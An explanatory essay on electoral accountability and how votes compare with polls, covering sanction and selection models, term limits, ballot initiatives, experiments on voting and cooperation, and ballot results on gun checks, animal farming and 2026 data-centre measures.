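Voting an officeholder out does not undo what she did in office. In Ferejohn's model every politician is the same, so voters lose nothing by replacing her. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, first printed in 1999, argued that this no longer holds if candidates differ even slightly. Voters who care about the next term should then pick whoever they expect to govern better, even if that means keeping someone who misbehaved. On this view, elections select "good types", meaning politicians who are competent or who want what voters want, and past conduct matters only as evidence of what a politician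 is like.

Selection can still improve conduct, because a selfish officeholder may behave well to pass for a good one. But it can reward the wrong decision. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, showed that officials who face re-election may pander to public opinion, and Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, turned their model into a laboratory game.

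In the game, an officeholder chooses between policies A and B and knows which one is better for voters, but voters do not. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that A is better, and that there is a 60% chance the officeholder shares their goals and a 40% chance she wants the opposite. If officeholders simply did what they wanted, those who shared voters' goals would choose A 70% of the time and the others 30% of the time. A voter who saw A should then put the chance that the officeholder shares the voters' goals at 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 78%. A voter who saw B should lower it to 39%.

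Voters who reason this way re-elect anyone who chooses A. An officeholder who wants re-election badly enough will choose A even when she knows B is better. Policy then matches what an issue poll would have found, which is a majority for A, and voters are worse off. This happens because voters must decide before they can see how the policy turned out, which is common with technical questions and slow-acting policies.

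Woon's participants were less calculating. Those playing voters were more likely to re-elect officeholders who made the popular choice, but they favoured incumbents in general, which weakened the incentive to pander. Most of those playing politicians ignored the incentive and chose the policy they preferred, even though they earned less on average. This is only limited reassurance about real politicians, who have won elections before and employ campaign advisers.

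An earlier experiment by Woon, *Democratic Accountability and Retrospective Voting* (2012), directly tested whether people vote to sanction past performance or to select better politicians. Participants had good reason to use past performance only as a clue to what a politician was like, but they strongly tended to reward or punish the performance itself. In *Reciprocity and Democratic Accountability*, Blumenthal and Nunnari (2024) list Woon's experiment among several laboratory and field studies in which voters rewarded fair treatment and punished unfair treatment even when they could have used their votes to choose better politicians.

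Blumenthal and Nunnari explain this by reciprocity, the wish to return kindness for kindness and harm for harm. The voter in their model compares the incumbent's estimated ability with a challenger's, then adds a bonus if the incumbent worked harder than the voter thought fair to expect, or subtracts a penalty if she did not. This makes the threat of punishment believable, because voters want to carry it out. Transparency about an officeholder's effort makes her work harder only if voters' reciprocity is strong enough. Voters who care only about ability have no reason to reward past effort for its own sake, because it brings them no benefit next term.

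Fearon's logic is sound for voters who look only to the future, but the experiments suggest that many also weigh past conduct. Officeholders still face a threat of punishment partly because voters are less strictly rational than his argument assumes.

### What changes when officeholders cannot run again

Term limits allow a test of the sanction model outside the laboratory. An officeholder in her last permitted term cannot run again, so the model predicts that she will do more of what she wants. *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared American governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Taxes and spending were higher under Democratic governors who could not run again, but Besley and Case found no similar pattern among Republicans.

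Their study shows that the next election can change policy, but not that it improves it. A governor who raises taxes in her last term might be serving herself or doing something useful that she had been afraid to do earlier. Corruption is a clearer test because hardly any voter wants it.

Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, studied Brazilian mayors, who may serve no more than two terms in a row. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money, so the records did not depend on who had complained or which mayors had enemies. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than mayors in their second term. If voters had already removed the worst mayors, those in their second term should have been more honest than average, so the comparison probably understates the effect of facing another election.

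Second-term mayors have also won twice, so they may be more skilled politicians. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with similarly skilled first-term mayors, those who went on to win re-election, and the gap remained. It was wider where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. Voters need information to punish a mayor, but newspapers and prosecutors also restrain mayors in their final term, so the prospect of re-election makes more difference where those restraints are weak.

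The prospect of a vote can also affect policy on minor issues. In *How Elections Matter*, List and Sturm (2006) found that electoral incentives strongly affected American governors' environmental policy, which is seldom the main issue in a state election. Governors who could run again spent more on the environment than those who could not in states where environmental groups had many members, and less in states where the groups were small. This fits the sanction model well, because a committed bloc can raise Δp on an issue most voters ignore.

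### The threat of going to the ballot

In states that allow initiatives, voters can also take a decision away from legislators without removing them. Legislators may change a policy in advance to prevent this. For example, a policy on a scale from 0 to 10 might stand at 3, where the legislature wants it, while the middle voter wants 6 and an interest group wants 8. If the group puts 8 on the ballot, it wins, because 8 is closer to 6 than 3 is. If the legislature first moves the policy to 5, voters will reject anything above 7, and the group may decide that moving it from 5 to 7 is not worth the cost of a campaign. The policy has then moved towards what the middle voter wants without a vote.

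Gerber (1996) developed this argument in *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* and tested it on laws requiring teenagers to get a parent's consent for an abortion. The laws were closer to the middle voter's preference in states that allow initiatives. In theory, if everybody knows what voters want, the threat can only help the middle voter. But a legislature that is unsure may give in to an extreme group whose proposal voters would have rejected.

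Matsusaka (2012), in *Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process*, tried to separate the effect of the threat of an initiative from the effect of the measures themselves. He checked whether each of the 50 American states' policies on nine issues, including the death penalty and same-sex marriage, matched what most people in the state wanted as of 2006. Policy matched the majority's view 61% of the time in states with initiatives and 47% of the time in the others.

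After allowing for the size of the majority and other differences between states, Matsusaka estimated that policy was 16 percentage points more likely to match majority opinion in states with initiatives than in states without them. Where an initiative was available but voters had not approved one on the issue, the advantage was 9 points, which he attributes to the threat of an initiative. Where voters had approved one, it was 35 points. Measures that failed at the ballot made no clear difference to how well policy matched opinion. They may still have signaled what voters wanted, because states where voters rejected a conservative proposal were 21 points more likely than states without initiatives to end up with the liberal policy.

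These estimates are rough. The difference between the estimated effects of the threat and of the measures themselves narrowly misses statistical significance, and much of the evidence for the measures comes from one issue, legislative term limits. Most of the surveys Matsusaka used were not designed to represent individual states. His results also appear to conflict with Caughey and Warshaw's finding that states with initiatives are no more responsive than others. But Caughey and Warshaw measured whether policy moved after opinion did, while Matsusaka measured whether the two matched at one moment. A standing threat could bring policy closer to what the majority wants without making it respond faster to later changes in opinion.

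If the threat of a vote worked perfectly, popular initiatives would never reach the ballot, because legislators would act first. Robinson (2021), in *Direct democracy in representative systems*, notes that American voters approved 29 of 39 initiatives in 2020, and that the winning measures averaged 62% support. With majorities that large, legislators can hardly have been unsure that most voters supported these measures.

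Robinson considered whether legislators who reject a proposal with majority support might be following their own districts. Suppose a state has ten districts of equal size, and 80% of voters favour the proposal in three of them but only 40% do in the other seven. Statewide support is 52%, yet seven of the ten legislators would represent their districts by voting no. But when Robinson checked district results for real initiatives, nearly all would have passed the legislature if members had followed their own districts.

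The successful initiatives cut across party lines more than most legislation does, and their donors were further from the political centre than the donors to winning legislators. Robinson suggests that legislators neglect proposals from outside their usual networks of parties and donors. His data cannot measure how often the threat of an initiative makes legislators act, because an initiative they forestall never reaches the ballot. Still, many popular initiatives do reach it, which suggests that legislators miss some threats.

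### What the ideal form requires of voters

Elections discipline officeholders best when voters know who did what, care enough about the issue to vote on it and have a credible alternative. In Ferejohn's model, any available challenger is enough to restrain the officeholder, even one who promises nothing, because voters would not believe the promises anyway. But voters trying to choose the better candidate need a challenger who would act differently. Where both parties agree on an issue, or one party always wins the seat, an election gives voters little chance to change policy on it.

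Whether enough people care varies by issue, and pollsters have only recently begun to measure this for frontier AI. Political scientists have argued most about the knowledge requirement. There is good evidence that voters can use information when they have it. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan compared Brazilian municipalities that had similar levels of corruption but whose audits came out either before or after the 2004 election. Corrupt mayors did worse when the audit came out before the vote, especially where a local radio station could report it.

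Voters seem to be much worse at rewarding prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. People notice help after a flood more than they notice damage that never happened. Some later research suggests that voters discount future benefits because they doubt the benefits will arrive, rather than because they are impatient.

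*Democracy for Realists* (2016), by Achen and Bartels, argues that most people vote according to group loyalties and how well off they have felt lately. It also argues that voters often punish officeholders for events beyond anyone's control, which Achen and Bartels call blind retrospection. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks that killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. They estimated that the attacks lowered President Wilson's share of the vote in the state's beach counties by about three points that November. They also found that presidents' parties lost votes because of droughts and floods.

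Fowler and Hall (2018), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, tested the example using data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county election results from 1872 to 2012. They found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect shrank when they made other reasonable statistical choices, and some of the town-level evidence depended on errors about boundary changes. When they ran the same kind of analysis on places and years without shark attacks, they often found equally striking "effects".

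The shark attacks are therefore poor evidence of blind retrospection, but the wider argument does not depend on them. Other researchers have accepted that disasters affect how people vote and offered an explanation that is kinder to voters. After a drought or flood, voters can judge how well officials prepared and responded, which they cannot do in a quiet year.

The sanction can still work when voters blame officeholders unfairly. Unfair blame raises an officeholder's chance of losing whether or not she complies, so it does not directly change Δp. But it weakens the sanction by making elections less predictable. In the earlier example, losing 3 points raised the chance of defeat by 0.24, enough to make the officeholder comply. If irrelevant events doubled the standard deviation of the result from 4 points to 8, the same 3-point drop would raise it by only 0.14. Her expected loss from defying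 voters would fall from 22 to 13, and she would ignore them.

### What politicians believe about voters

Officeholders act on their own estimate of Δp, which may be wrong. In *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior*, Lucas, Sheffer and colleagues (2024) asked 982 national and regional politicians in 11 countries what drives voters' choices. The politicians placed themselves on a 0-to-10 scale in eight debates, such as whether voters think about the short or the long term. More than 12,000 citizens answered the same questions.

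From their answers, Lucas and colleagues classed 73% of the politicians as "democratic realists", who tend to see voters as short-sighted, self-interested and unfair in whom they blame, much as Achen and Bartels do. Only 16% were "democratic optimists", who see voters as knowledgeable and interested in policy. A majority of politicians were realists in every country. About a third of citizens fell into each group.

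On average, politicians rated voters' knowledge no lower than citizens did, so this was not simply contempt for voters. The clearest differences were that politicians were more inclined than citizens to think voters focus on the short term, vote on one or two issues, and blame politicians for things they cannot control.

Those beliefs give politicians different incentives. Politicians who expect blame whatever they do have less reason to behave well for the sake of re-election. Those who expect voters to focus on the short term may neglect slower problems. An earlier study of Canadian local politicians found that those with this expectation were more likely to choose short-term solutions. But politicians who believe people vote on single issues have reason to fear a small, committed group, even when most of the public is indifferent.

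Lucas and colleagues also cite Soontjens and Walgrave (2021), who found that politicians spend more time and effort learning what the public thinks when they expect voters to hold them to account. Much of the influence of polls may therefore depend on elections, because officeholders who fear defeat have the strongest reason to read polls.

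## How does voting change what citizens do?

Citizens can't be removed for voting carelessly, as officeholders can for governing badly, and under a secret ballot nobody else knows how they voted. If voting makes people think harder or accept results more readily, it must be for some reason other than fear of being held accountable.

### Mill's case for voting in public

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that each voter holds the vote as a trust for the public. A vote gives power over other people, and Mill thought nobody could have a moral right to that. If the vote belonged to the voter as a house does, Mill argued, nobody could blame him for selling it. Mill thought the voter had a duty to vote for the public good as he saw it, and that his choice had "no more to do with his personal wishes than the verdict of a juryman".

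Mill also believed that public duties educate the people who perform them. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* quotes him as saying that such duties call on a citizen "to weigh interests not his own". It also cites Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought juries were slower than judges and worse at law, but defended them because they teach people to take responsibility. Jurors, however, hear the evidence and argue over it together, which voting does not require. In an 1840 essay on Tocqueville, Mill doubted that a political act performed once every few years would change anyone much.

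Mill thought voting could educate voters only if they believed society expected them to act for others. He feared that a man who voted in secret would think the vote was his to use as he liked, so he wanted people to vote openly and answer to their neighbours. Only men could vote for Parliament at the time, and Mill suggested that a man's wife and daughters were entitled to know if he backed a candidate who would let married women own property.

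He accepted secret voting where powerful people could punish voters, as in the late Roman republic, but thought British landlords and employers were losing that power. He thought open voting would still be needed under universal suffrage, because people act on selfish motives more readily when nobody is watching.

Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived the argument for open voting in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). They reasoned that one vote in a large electorate almost never changes the result, so even a voter who wants a good outcome has little reason to choose with care. But most people want others to think well of them, however large the electorate is. If they had to vote publicly, they would lean towards choices they could defend.

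Publicity affects whether people vote. Before a Michigan primary in 2006, Gerber, Green and Larimer sent some households a letter that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an updated list afterwards. Turnout was 37.8% among people who got this letter and 29.7% among those who got no letter. It is less clear that publicity improves their choices. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock's review of psychological experiments, found that people who expect to justify themselves think more carefully if they don't know their audience's views, but tend to adopt those views if they do. Open voting might therefore lead people to conform rather than think carefully in a town where everyone knows what the neighbours think.

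Secrecy also makes it hard to buy or force votes, because the person doing so cannot check how the vote was cast. Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) found that before the reform, right-wing parties did much better in places where many farm workers depended on landowners, and that this advantage disappeared afterward. Where employers still have that kind of power, the case for secrecy is much stronger than the case for openness.

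### What an informed vote is worth

Suppose a woman intends to vote and is deciding whether to spend an evening studying the question first. Choosing well affects the result only if her vote decides it, so

expected benefit = p × B

p is the chance that a citizen's vote decides the result, and B is what the better result is worth to her. If n people vote, the possible vote shares are 1/n apart, so the chance of a result at exactly 50% is about f/n, where f is the height at 50% of the probability curve for the vote share. If the curve is a bell centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points, f is 1/(0.04 × √(2π)), or about 10, and p is about 10/n. The stakes in the table are invented, and the last two rows assume the better result is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans or 1,000 townspeople.

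| | National election | Town vote |
|---|---|---|
| People voting (n) | 150 million | 400 |
| Chance that one vote decides (p) | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 40 |
| Value of the better result to the voter | $10,000 | $500 |
| Expected benefit to the voter | $0.0007 | $12.50 |
| Value of the better result to everyone | $34 billion | $100,000 |
| Expected benefit to everyone | About $2,300 | $2,500 |

These figures overstate the expected benefit of studying. If one side is expected to get 60% of the vote, p, the chance that a single vote decides the election, falls more than twentyfold. Studying also helps only if it moves the voter from the worse choice to the better one. And American presidential elections are decided state by state, and most states are not close. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average voter's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election was about 1 in 60 million.

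The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most citizens have little reason to study politics because one vote is so unlikely to decide an election. This is now called rational ignorance. The argument fits national elections much better than town votes, where an evening's reading might be worthwhile. It also assumes that voters care only about themselves. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) pointed out that in a larger country more people benefit from a good result, which offsets the smaller chance of deciding it. But a voter who cares about everyone must still believe that she can tell which result is better.

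Self-interest is also a poor explanation for why people vote at all. *What Is Voting?* (Bierson, 2020) notes that almost any other use of the time makes more sense if a vote has no real chance of deciding the election. One explanation, developed in Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's *Democracy and Decision* (1993), is that people vote to express themselves, much as fans cheer for a team. Shoppers get what they choose and pay for it, but someone who votes for an expensive, generous policy enjoys supporting it and almost never causes the expense. People may therefore vote for generous or vindictive policies that they would reject if the decision were theirs alone.

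In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Bryan Caplan argued that people enjoy some false beliefs, such as the belief that foreign trade makes a country poorer, and keep them because a mistaken vote has almost no consequences for the person who casts it. In his view, these mistakes affect policy because they tend in the same direction, whereas many mistakes caused by ignorance alone might cancel out. His main evidence was a survey in which the public disagreed with economists even after he adjusted for income and job security, so his argument depends on the economists being right.

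Laboratory tests of expressive voting have produced conflicting results. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) found that participants were more likely to vote for a morally better but personally costly option when their votes were less likely to decide the result. Tyran (2004) found no such pattern when participants voted on whether everyone should give money to charity. Participants in that study tended to vote yes if they expected others to vote yes.

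### Do voters think harder than people who answer polls?

Influence over the result doesn't give voters in a national election more reason to think than people who answer a poll. In an unweighted poll of 1,000, each person contributes a tenth of a percentage point to the published figure, far more than one voter among millions contributes to an election result. A voter might still think harder because a campaign has reached her, she has had weeks to consider the question, or she feels responsible for the answer.

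Campaigns teach people about the question on the ballot. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, compared Indonesian villages that chose public works by ballot with villages that chose them at meetings. People in the ballot villages were 34 percentage points more likely to say someone had lobbied them and about 19 points more likely to know which general project had won, but they were no more likely to have discussed village development. In the United States, Seabrook, Dyck and Lascher (2015) found little sign that ballot measures increase general political knowledge.

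Extra time also helps people answer correctly, at least on factual questions. Prior and Lupia (2008), in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, gave some American survey respondents a day to answer such questions and paid others for correct answers. These changes raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%. Ordinary pollsters expect an answer within seconds, while voters usually have weeks, though many may not use them. Two experiments tested whether people paid to vote would inform themselves. Shineman (2018) found that they did in San Francisco, while Loewen, Milner and Hicks (2008) found little or no effect among students in Quebec.

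The sense of responsibility that voting may create is harder to measure. Bierson cites evidence that people mostly vote for what they think is best for the country, as Mill wanted. But some of that evidence comes from surveys in which people describe their own motives, and respondents may be just as public-spirited when nothing depends on their answers, or may only want to seem so. Jury service provides better evidence. Gastil and colleagues found that Americans who had seldom voted before serving on a criminal jury voted more often after deliberating on one. However, unlike voters in a booth, jurors decide in a group of a dozen and must explain themselves to one another.

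The argument that voters think harder is strongest when it rests on campaigns and time to think, and a pollster could partly provide both. There is little evidence that the ballot itself makes people think harder.

### Do people cooperate more with a rule they chose?

Voting may also affect how people behave once they know the result. Researchers have found that tax evasion is lower in Swiss cantons where citizens take more part in decisions, and that farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves. But communities that make their own rules may have been more cooperative to begin with. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to separate this possibility from an effect of voting itself.

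In one experiment, 276 students at Brown University were split into groups of four and played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs within their group. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10, so defecting earned more whatever the partner did. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. With the fine, players could expect to earn more by cooperating only if they were at least about 94% sure their partner would cooperate too.

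In some groups, chosen at random, the computer then ignored the votes and decided by chance whether to impose the fine. Players learned whether their votes had counted. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round after the vote.

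| Player's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group rejected the fine | Computer left the fine out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| All players | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

Among groups whose votes counted, cooperation was about 55 percentage points higher with the fine than without it. Part of that gap arose because supporters of the fine made up 76% of players in groups that adopted it and 31% in groups that rejected it. Without a fine, supporters cooperated about 9 points more often than opponents, so this difference in membership accounts for about 4 points (0.45 × 9). Dal Bó and colleagues attributed about 36 points to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it.

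Players might also have cooperated more because they learned from a vote for the fine that their partners favoured cooperation. To test this, the researchers ran more sessions in which they told players whether at least two members of their group had voted for the fine. Supporters who knew this, but had the fine imposed on them, cooperated 62.5% of the time, well below 82%. The information could account for only about a fifth of the difference.

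The experiment has two weaknesses. First, when the researchers compared only groups whose votes had tied, where chance alone decided the outcome, the difference was smaller and mostly not statistically significant. Second, every player voted, so the comparison group was made up of people whose votes had been overruled. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from resentment at being ignored instead of commitment to a rule that players had chosen.

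Later results are mixed. *The democracy effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2024) confirmed the original finding with a different statistical method, but found no effect in a new experiment in which people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting may therefore help mainly when people need to trust one another to cooperate. *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change* (Kamei, 2016) found that people who had successfully voted for a policy may cooperate more even when a later policy is imposed without a vote.

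Markussen and Tyran reviewed the research in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (2023). Many studies find that people cooperate more under rules they chose, but so many others find no effect that Markussen and Tyran don't consider it established. Approving a rule by vote seems to make it more legitimate in some cultures but not in others. Dannenberg and Gallier add in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* that many players never adopt a helpful rule and often do badly without one. In Dal Bó's experiment, 47% of the students voted against the fine. Giving people a choice can therefore leave them worse off than imposing a good rule, even if they comply better with rules they choose.

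### Indonesian villages and their public works

Olken ran a field experiment in 49 villages that were applying for money for roads, wells and similar works. Each village proposed one general project and one chosen only by women. He randomly assigned 17 villages to decide by ballot and 32 at meetings. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, while an average of 807 voted, or 79% of those eligible.

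The ballot barely changed what kind of general project villages chose. Roads and bridges were 59% of the choices by ballot and 61% at meetings. The ballot changed the women's projects more, moving them to poorer parts of the village, though the kinds of project chosen came closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken suspects that leaders had more say over what poorer neighbourhoods proposed, and that the ballot did not change this.

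Voting raised villagers' satisfaction much more than it changed which projects were chosen. The share of villagers who thought the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in villages that held ballots. About 84% of villagers there planned to contribute labour, compared with 70% where meetings decided. Most of the increase remained when Olken controlled for each project's type and location and for whether it was the villager's favourite. Only women could vote on the women's project, and only women were clearly more satisfied.

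This is good evidence that taking part can make people happier with much the same decision. But side deals might explain some of the effect. One village head persuaded a neighbourhood to vote for another neighbourhood's road by promising to seek one for them later. Olken found no sign that such promises were common. He interviewed villagers before construction began, so he measured what they intended to do, and their satisfaction may have faded later. The effects were strongest in poorer villages.

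### From small groups to a nation

Dal Bó and colleagues said it was unclear whether their findings apply to a state or nation. In a group of four whose votes count, each player has about a 3-in-8 chance of deciding the result if the others are equally likely to vote either way, while a national voter has almost no chance. Players also interact after the vote with the people they voted with, whereas a national voter will never meet most of the others. In the first round after the vote, only the fine's supporters cooperated more because their group had chosen it, and a close national vote leaves nearly half the voters on the losing side. Opponents in those groups did cooperate more in some later rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

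National opinion research also suggests that people's acceptance of a result depends on how the vote went. Arnesen and colleagues (2019) asked Norwegians about hypothetical advisory referendums on EU membership. Respondents were more willing to say the government should follow the result if turnout was high, the majority was large and their own side had won. A national vote may still make people more willing to accept a decision, but probably by much less than in Olken's villages, and least among those who lost.

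Being polled seems to change people less than voting does. In a small study in 1987, Greenwald and colleagues found that students who were asked whether they expected to vote were more likely to vote. Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003) repeated the study with many more people and found no effect. Long interviews for academic election studies do seem to raise turnout somewhat, perhaps because an hour of questions about politics makes people more interested in it.

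No comparable experiment has tested whether people follow a rule more willingly after a poll about it. The closest parallel to a poll in Dal Bó's experiment is the vote that the computer ignored, because those players stated a preference that had no effect. They cooperated less than players whose votes counted. But every group was asked to vote, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would rather be asked and ignored than not asked at all.

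## Do polls and votes on the same question give the same answer?

If voting changed how people judge a policy, its support in polls should differ from its share of the vote. The fullest American comparison is *When Mass Opinion Goes to the Ballot Box*, by Jonathan Robinson of the voter-data company Catalist and the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw. They found that policies with more support in polls clearly tend to get a larger share of the vote, but that large majorities in polls tend to be smaller in the actual vote.

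### Some 200 measures and the polls that match them

The study covers statewide ballot measures going back to 1958 (Morris 2021, *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*). The researchers matched measures with poll questions on the same policies, which produced about 200 pairs, Robinson told podcast host Grossmann (2022, *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*).

Most of the polls were national and had too few respondents in any one state to give a reliable figure for it. The researchers therefore used a method called multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. They first fitted a model that predicts a person's answer from traits such as race, sex and education, and from features of the state, such as how rich or conservative it is. Where a state has few respondents of some type, the model relies more on similar people elsewhere. The researchers then combined the predictions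 in proportion to the people who actually live in the state:

state support = Σ(N × s) / ΣN

N is the number of residents of a given type and s is the predicted support among them. If 60% of a state's adults have no degree, and predicted support for a policy is 70% among them and 85% among graduates, the estimate for the state is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 85, or 76%. Real models use many more types. In a review, Caughey and Warshaw (2019) report that MRP works well with samples of a few thousand and predicts state opinion better than averaging each state's own respondents, though they also cite a study that raises doubts about it.

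The correlation between estimated support and the vote was between 0.6 and 0.7, so the estimates account for somewhat under half of the variation in results. People who answer issue polls are therefore not choosing at random. The polls overstated support for both liberal and conservative measures that were popular, such as background checks for gun buyers and higher minimum wages on the liberal side, and parental consent for a teenager's abortion on the conservative side. Minimum wage measures usually had enough support to pass anyway. The gaps between polls and votes were smallest on issues that divided the public evenly.

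Any imperfect match between polls and votes would produce some of this shrinkage. Suppose the poll estimates and the results are equally spread out and correlate at 0.65. A measure that polls 25 points above the average measure should finish only about 16 points above the average result (0.65 × 25), even if nobody changes their mind, because the highest estimates tend to include the largest overestimates. Morris also reports that polls understated support for unpopular measures. That fits the statistical explanation better than a general reluctance to vote yes, which would lower support for every measure.

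### Status quo bias

Some popular measures lose far more than 9 points, and Robinson and his co-authors suspected the cause was status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are when a change is actually on offer. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991) found an example among Californian electricity customers. Some had reliable service, while others had frequent power cuts and lower rates. When offered six combinations of reliability and price, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and about 6% chose what the other group had.

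A voter who likes the idea of a ballot measure but cannot tell whether its text has a flaw may rationally prefer the existing law, whose effects she knows.

*Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates*, by Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, describes two sets of survey experiments. In May 2020 the researchers tested questions about government-run health insurance and paid family leave on roughly 3,000 people. They asked some respondents whether they would support a government-run healthcare system, for instance, and others whether they would support "changing from the current system" to one. They also tried both versions as a choice between two policies.

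The second set, in May 2022, had about 6,000 respondents and asked about policies that had been on real ballots: background checks, parental consent, legal marijuana and expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Respondents saw the usual poll question, a version stressing that the policy would change the law, or the wording of a real ballot measure.

Robinson and his co-authors concluded that status quo bias probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between polls and results, and the effect did not always go in the direction they predicted. Robinson told Grossmann that the people who were swayed were mostly unsure or only weakly in favour. The ballot language sometimes lowered support as much as the reminder about change did. It may have done so by reminding people that the law would change or simply by putting them off, and the experiment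 cannot show which.

*Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021), also based on survey experiments, argues instead that opponents have an advantage because negative arguments persuade people more than positive ones. On this account, uninformed voters do not start out inclined to vote no. If so, a measure that nobody campaigns against should keep most of its support.

### Gun background checks

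In 2016 Nevadans voted on whether private gun sales should require a background check on the buyer. Warshaw's model estimated that 86% of them supported checks on all sales, including at gun shows and online. Only 50.4% voted yes. In Maine, 52% voted no on the same day, although polling had suggested 83% support.

In June 2022, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Nate Cohn of *The New York Times* argued that the overwhelming support for background checks in national surveys did not appear when four Democratic-leaning states voted on them. NRA-ILA (2022), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, which opposes such laws, repeated his figures with approval. Cohn also noted that the measures' supporters had outspent the gun lobby, so money does not easily explain the result.

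Mark Mellman, a Democratic pollster who had worked for the Nevada campaign, replied in *Mellman: Polls vs. initiative results* (2022) that the measures won in three of the four states, with yes votes ranging from 48% to 63%. He thought ballot results were often poor measures of opinion on the underlying issue. A typical poll asked whether people supported background checks on all potential gun buyers, while Nevada's ballot asked whether to amend "Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes" and went on to mention exceptions and federally licensed dealers. When Mellman's firm tested several lawyers' drafts of the same measure, support varied by 25 points.

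Mellman also blamed the campaign. Opponents told Nevadans that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would become a crime, although the measure exempted such loans. And more than half the electorate were gun owners, Republicans or both, so the vote could become an expression of identity. Returns from Maine support his point about identity. Robinson told Grossmann that Cohn had found local results on the gun measure there followed the presidential vote more closely than the vote for Congress did.

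Mellman's explanations are plausible, but 86% is still not a good forecast of support for a law. Any bill has legal text, exceptions and opponents looking for its weakest clause, whether voters or legislators decide on it. The 86% measures approval of an idea, while the 50.4% measures willingness to enact one version of it after a campaign. Robinson suggested that some "smart averaging" of the two might give a fair picture, but it is unclear what such an average would measure. A legislator who wants to predict constituents' reaction to a bill would learn more from a poll that describes its main provisions and gives the other side's best argument.

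Polls on a measure itself can come much closer. The Fulcrum reports that 57% of Ohio voters approved a right to abortion in the state constitution in 2023, and that pollsters who asked Ohio voters about the proposal a month before the vote found 58% in favour. People may also disagree about what the status quo is. Robinson noted that after the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022, supporters of a state right could present it as a return to how things had been.

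### Slaughterhouses and factory farms

Polls and votes have also diverged on animal farming, though mostly by less than on background checks. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that 49% of adults supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Researchers at Oklahoma State University repeated the slaughterhouse question and got almost the same result. Nearly three-quarters of the supporters in their survey said they knew that without slaughterhouses they would be unable to eat meat, although very few Americans are vegetarians.

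| Vote | Proposal | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, September 2022 | Put an end to factory farming into the constitution, with up to 25 years to adapt | 37% |
| Denver, November 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | About 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, November 2024 | Phase out large confined-animal farms within three years | About 15% |

The American comparison is loose because the polls were national and the votes local. But Denver and Sonoma are well to the left of the country, so one would expect more support there. The ballot measures also threatened specific local businesses. Denver's ban would have closed one plant, a lamb slaughterhouse with about 160 workers, and Sonoma's voters knew local farms that would have had to shrink or shut.

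Switzerland gives a better test because pollsters there asked about the initiative itself. In August 2022, about a month before the vote, polls showed a narrow majority in favour, but only 37% of voters supported it. A difference between an abstract idea and a legal text cannot explain that fall. The government, Parliament and the main farmers' organisation all opposed the initiative, and the campaign probably persuaded many people that it would raise prices or was unnecessary. Differences in turnout may have added to the fall.

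Voters have accepted stricter farming rules that stop short of a ban. In 2016 about 78% of Massachusetts voters approved minimum space requirements for farm animals, and about 63% of California voters did the same in 2018. The poll answers on slaughterhouses may therefore reflect dislike of how farms treat animals more than a wish to end meat production.

### The data-centre votes of 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the congressional elections, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and most internet services. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections.

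| What voters decided | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month halt | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 |
| Required a public vote on certain large developments | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Expressed opposition in an advisory vote | 2 |
| Declined to express support in an advisory vote | 7 |
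| Refused to rezone or open land for data centres | 5 |
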